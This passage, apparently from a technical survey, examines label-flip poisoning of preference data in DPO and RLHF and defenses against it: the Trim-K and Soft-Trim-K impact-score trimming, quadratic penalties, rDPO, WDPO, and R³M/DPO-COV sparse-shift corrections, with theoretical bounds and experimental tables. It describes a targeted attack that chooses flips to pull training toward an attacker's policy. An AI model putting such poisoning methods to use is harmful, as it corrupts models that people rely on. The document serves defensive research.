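The √α rate seems to hold for the stronger adversary too. Changing αn labels can alter any policy's average squared loss by only a multiple of α, which allows an error of order √α, as with the logarithmic loss. The same reasoning gives √(cα) for late corruption.

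A second version of the method protects prompts and responses as well as labels. The learner sees the raw data but picks its policy at random, favoring policies with low squared loss, so that one person's comparison hardly affects the choice. The sampling error then grows by a factor of 1 + 1/√ε, where ε is the privacy level. At ε = 0.1 this factor is about 4, compared with 20 for randomized response. Corruption still adds √α. This sampling isn't practical for a large class, and Zhou and colleagues present the result as a benchmark for future algorithms.

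### Why a flipped label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study a defense that removes data, unlike the methods above. They consider log-linear DPO with an adversary who flips up to K labels.

The defense relies on the identity ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, which the comparison of rDPO and cDPO also uses, so flipping a label adds the margin m to the loss. For a log-linear policy, the margin is linear in the weights, so the gradient of the extra term is the constant βv, where v is the winner's features minus the loser's.

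For example, if the policy gives the labeled winner a 90% chance, the comparison contributes −0.1βv to the gradient before the flip and 0.9βv afterward. At 50%, the contributions are −0.5βv and 0.5βv, so the flip adds βv in both cases.

The length of βv, which Yang and colleagues call the impact score, is therefore known before training starts. A label that has already been flipped gives the same score, because a flip only reverses the sign of v.

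Trim-K removes the K comparisons with the highest scores, which are those where a flipped label would do the most harm, and runs DPO on the rest. It doesn't try to find the flipped labels, so it also removes clean comparisons. Soft-Trim-K keeps all comparisons but gives the K highest-scoring ones less weight, with the least weight on the highest scores.

Trimming leaves two errors in the gradient, compared with DPO on the full clean dataset. The first is the bias of the defense itself, because the remaining comparisons may differ from the removed ones even if every label is right. The second comes from flips that survive the trimming. If δ is the highest score left and T is the sum of the removed scores, then

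bias from the defense ≤ (Kδ + T)/n,

bias from surviving flips ≤ Kδ/(n − K).

Without a defense, K flips change the gradient by at most T/n, which is already part of the first bound. The sum of the two bounds is therefore never better than the guarantee for ordinary DPO. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comparisons have score 2 and the others have score 0.2. For K = 100, the guarantee is 0.20 without trimming and 0.24 with it. But the defense's actual bias may be much smaller than its bound. If that bias is zero, the only error comes from the flips that survive trimming, and it is at most 0.022.

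Yang and colleagues then use the gradient error to bound the distance between policies. If the trimmed loss has curvature of at least μ in the region where training occurs, the weights are within (gradient error)/μ of those from clean DPO, and the KL divergence between the two policies is at most half the square of that distance. Trimming removes the comparisons with the largest feature differences, which tend to contribute most to the curvature, so μ may be small. Adding a quadratic penalty for moving away from the reference weights increases μ but introduces another bias.

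These theorems compare the policy with the one clean DPO would have produced. They don't bound regret, because the clean policy may itself be poor if coverage is weak. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of D from the clean policy can lower expected reward by at most √(D/2) times the range of the reward. But the bound on D is often too loose for this conversion to help. In the experiment where trimming worked best, the weights were still 8.25 away from those of clean DPO, and any distance above 2 makes the converted bound useless.

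### How trimming performed

The main experiment used 160,000 training comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset built from Reddit. The policy was log-linear in 384 features from a small frozen text encoder, so no language model was trained. Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the comparisons with the highest impact scores, or with a targeted attack. The targeted attack chooses flips whose gradient shifts sum to the amount needed to pull DPO toward a policy the attacker has chosen.

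The table shows the KL divergence from clean DPO, measured on 100 candidate responses per prompt. Lower is better, and "penalty" means the quadratic penalty. WDPO is an existing method designed for changes in the data distribution.

| Method | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
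| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

rDPO is the best method for random flips, which it assumes, and by far the worst in this table for targeted ones. Knowing the share of flipped labels doesn't help if the flips aren't random. On these candidate responses, a divergence of 1.079 could cost up to 73% of the reward range, compared with at most 9% for 0.018.

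Trim-K works very well when the attacker flips exactly the comparisons that it removes. The remaining divergence of 0.018 is the same as when Trim-K trims 30% of a clean dataset, so all of it comes from the trimming. Against the targeted attack, Trim-K removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons and did worse than DPO with no defense.

Most of the protection against the targeted attack came from the penalty. Adding trimming to the penalty lowered the divergence only from 0.130 to 0.118, and WDPO did better than both. Even without an attack, WDPO's divergence from clean DPO was 0.096, almost as high as under attack, which suggests that it is less affected by bad labels partly because it learns less from any labels.

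Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on smaller samples of SHP, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues (HH-RLHF), each with 6,000 training comparisons. These divergences cover only two responses per prompt, so they aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

| Dataset | Flipped labels | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
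| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

With 5% of the labels flipped, neither the penalty nor trimming improved on plain DPO. With 30% flipped, the penalty reduced the divergence by 40–61%, and trimming added little. In another test with 20% flipped, Yang and colleagues chose K by comparing the results with the clean policy, which a real defender wouldn't have. For Trim-K without the penalty, K = 0 was best in eight of nine runs.

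For neural policies, the gradient shift depends on the current weights, so a score computed before training can become outdated. In a test with a small nonlinear policy and 30% targeted flips, trimming with the penalty lowered the divergence from 0.141 to 0.115, and recomputing the scores during training lowered it to 0.106. The theory doesn't cover this case.

### Bad labels as sparse outliers

R³M, which Bukharin and colleagues proposed in 2024, estimates the corruption together with the reward. It gives each comparison its own shift in the reward gap and penalizes the shift by λ times its size, which keeps most shifts at zero. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea and corrects the original noise model, in which the probabilities of the two possible labels didn't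 add up to 1.

Chen and colleagues solve for the best shift exactly. If the reward function gives the observed label a probability of at least 1 − λ, the shift is zero. Otherwise, the shift raises that probability to 1 − λ. No label can therefore have a weight above λ in the fit. With λ = ½, a label that the reward function gives a 1% probability has a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.99 in ordinary maximum likelihood. Setting λ to 1 or more turns the correction off.

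The cap can also bias the fit when annotators honestly disagree. With λ = ½ and unlimited clean labels, a response that wins 60% of its comparisons gets a fitted win probability of 67%, and one that wins 90% gets 94%. With λ = 0.9, both fits are correct, but the weight of the suspicious label falls only from 0.99 to 0.9.

Zhou and colleagues point out that R³M's theory bounds the error of the fitted reward but not the regret of a policy trained on it. Chen and colleagues bound the policy's performance, measured with a penalty for long responses. Their method, DPO-COV, adds two terms to the DPO loss, one for the shifts and one for pessimism. The pessimism term raises the probability of responses from a baseline policy, much like supervised fine-tuning.

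They report rates that match the best known ones for clean data. As the rare-response example showed, such rates are possible in general only if the total corruption is small relative to the dataset. Huang and colleagues' lower bound for DPO with a supervised fine-tuning loss applies even when every label is clean, so a 1/√n rate for this kind of pessimism needs more than a small coverage coefficient for the comparator.
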